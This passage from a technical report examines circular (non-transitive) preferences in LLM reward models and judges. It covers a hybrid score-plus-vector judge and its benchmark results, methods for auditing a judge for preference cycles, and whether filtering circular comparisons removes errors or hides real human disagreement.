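*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a judge with separate parts for ranked and circular preferences, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and a vector $v_i$ of length one, and predicts

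$$\log\frac{p(i\succ j)}{1-p(i\succ j)}=r_i-r_j+v_i^\top W v_j.$$

The matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the answers reverses the sign of the last term. In two dimensions, that term is proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors. With equal scores and a weight of one, three vectors 120 degrees apart give each answer a 70% chance of beating the next, almost exactly matching the three-style judge. The full model also adjusts the circular part's weight for each prompt.

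The score makes it possible to represent both a cycle and an answer that beats all its members. Two-dimensional vectors alone can't do this, because an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn.

The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test in which the judge must identify the best of several answers. The vector and hybrid results are from the better of two vector sizes.

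| Base model | Scores only | Vectors only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the better alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 points. These modest gains don't show that real preferences are only slightly circular, because the benchmark mostly tests for correct answers. A judge that scored every response accurately could get everything right, and no judge gets credit for reproducing circular preferences.

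The gains may not come from circular preferences. Removing individual design features changed the hybrid's average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, so a gain of 0.85 could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The Llama hybrid got one more item right out of 102 on questions with several equally good answers, though *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* presents these questions as a particular strength.

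The two parts also overlap. If the vectors captured only circular preferences, they should average to zero. In one trained model, their average had a length of about 0.53, on a scale where the maximum is 1, so the vectors also encoded a good deal of ordinary ranking. The size of the vector term is therefore a poor measure of how circular the preferences are.

The hybrid model can learn cycles. Its accuracy approached 100% on artificial data in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. A better test of real preferences would use human comparisons of every pair among three or more answers, and hold out the last comparison in each triple. After seeing that A beats B and B beats C, a judge that only gives scores will almost always predict that A beats C. If the hybrid correctly predicted that C beats A in a substantial share of cases, that would be direct evidence of predictable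 cycles.

### A direct audit of the judge

A developer can find circles without a training run by having the judge compare answers that the policy has already generated.

An audit that draws its answers at random from one checkpoint can miss some of the styles. In round 10 of the three-style run, 86% of answers are friendly, so three answers drawn at random include all three styles only 2.3% of the time. The audit should instead draw one answer from each of three checkpoints about a third of a cycle apart, or choose one answer in each recurring style. If the developer hasn't seen a cycle, early, middle and late checkpoints are a reasonable start.

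For 300 prompts with three answers each, judging every pair four times in each order takes 7,200 comparisons. The developer averages the two orders before deciding which answer won. If the judge always returns the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, the repeats add nothing, and those comparisons are better used on reworded versions of the answers.

The usual benchmark of 25% is not strict enough for a judge with noisy verdicts. If evenly spaced scores give win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%, single verdicts form a circle 22% of the time, even though the judge has a perfect ranking. With the circular three-style judge, the figure is 37%. A better benchmark comes from fitting scores to each prompt's win rates, simulating the same number of verdicts from those scores, and counting the circles.

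Another check is to split the verdicts into two halves. A circle due to noise will usually vanish or change direction in the second half, while a stable one will return. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is necessary to measure both consistency within a run and stability between runs. A judge could rank differently in each run without ever producing a circle, or it could repeat the same circle in every run. In tests on prioritising homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

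With more than three answers per prompt, counting wins is enough. In a triple without a circle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. If answer $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons, it is the winner in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ triples, so the number of circular triples among $n$ answers is

$$\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}.$$

Five answers form ten triples. If the answers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, seven of those triples are transitive and three are circular; the maximum for five answers is five circular triples. Liu and colleagues' judge compared every pair among five answers in each round, so their training data would be enough to compute this count. Pokharel and colleagues show that when pairs are missing at random, the rate of circular triples among complete triples is still unbiased. But if only half of the pairs are available, only one triple in eight is complete.

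The last step is to check whether the circles run in the same direction on different prompts. Circles that run in opposite directions cancel in the average margins, and may also cancel during training if training on one prompt affects the others.

### What does the training run add?

Under exact iterative IPO with a fixed judge, the policy's path depends only on the preference matrix, the starting policy and the training settings. A cycle therefore gives no information about the judge beyond what is in the complete matrix. But nobody can fill in a matrix for all the answers a language model might write.

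Training searches that matrix by moving the policy, each round, toward answers that beat its current ones. It may therefore reach answers whose preferences form a cycle, even if a random sample from the starting policy would almost never include them. Training also adds up small advantages over many rounds, so it can reveal a weak preference that holds across thousands of prompts but is hard to see on any single one.

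However, this search takes a lot of compute. The 42-round run proposed earlier would take around nine days on eight graphics cards, whereas an audit needs a few thousand comparisons. A regularised method could also converge and hide the cycle. It makes sense to run the audit first and use an existing training run mainly to choose which answers to compare. If a cycle has already appeared, the audit can show whether its leading styles really beat one another and whether the result holds when the order or wording changes.

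### Errors to remove, or disagreements to keep?

Yu and colleagues treat circular comparisons as low-quality data. Their filter finds groups of answers linked by circular preferences, ranks the answers in each group by number of wins, and deletes the comparisons that contradict the ranking, about 20% of the data. Judges trained on the remainder scored 50.5% on their measure of non-transitivity, compared with 64.3% for judges trained on everything. In the main comparison, deleting a random 20% gave results similar to the full data, so the improvement came from the choice of comparisons to delete.

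The filtered judges were more consistent but hardly more accurate. Their agreement with human majorities rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions out of 650. The human data contain only two answers per question, so they can't show whether people would have had the circular preferences the filter deleted.

Cycles on factual questions are clearly errors, because no difference in values is at stake. When Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B to compare city populations, its choices fitted several conflicting rankings. Two of them put Denver third in the United States, while the dominant one put it 41st among the 50 cities. Denver actually ranks 19th.

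On moral questions, a cycle could instead come from people holding different rankings. Chawla and colleagues inferred three rankings from human responses to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The most common, with a weight of 59%, favors sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives. If such differences produced a cycle, deleting comparisons until one ranking remained would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

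In the example of the three voters, the disagreement is evenly balanced. Each style has one win, so the filter would mark all three as tied and, if the judge wasn't allowed to record ties, delete every comparison. A judge trained on the remaining data would have no evidence that people disagree strongly about these styles.

Weakening the circular part of a judge has had mixed results. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained policies with a schedule that ignored the circular part at first, then phased it in. With the judge based on Gemma-2B, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 43.0% to 44.75%. But the schedule also strengthened the scores, so the gain doesn't show that the circular preferences were errors. With the Llama judge, training without the schedule did better on another benchmark in the second round.

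When people make the comparisons, recording how long each decision took could help distinguish near-ties from differences that people find hard to see. Xing analysed about 32,000 decisions in which people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. Preference judgements may behave differently, but response times are easy to record, and a developer can't recover them later from the choices.
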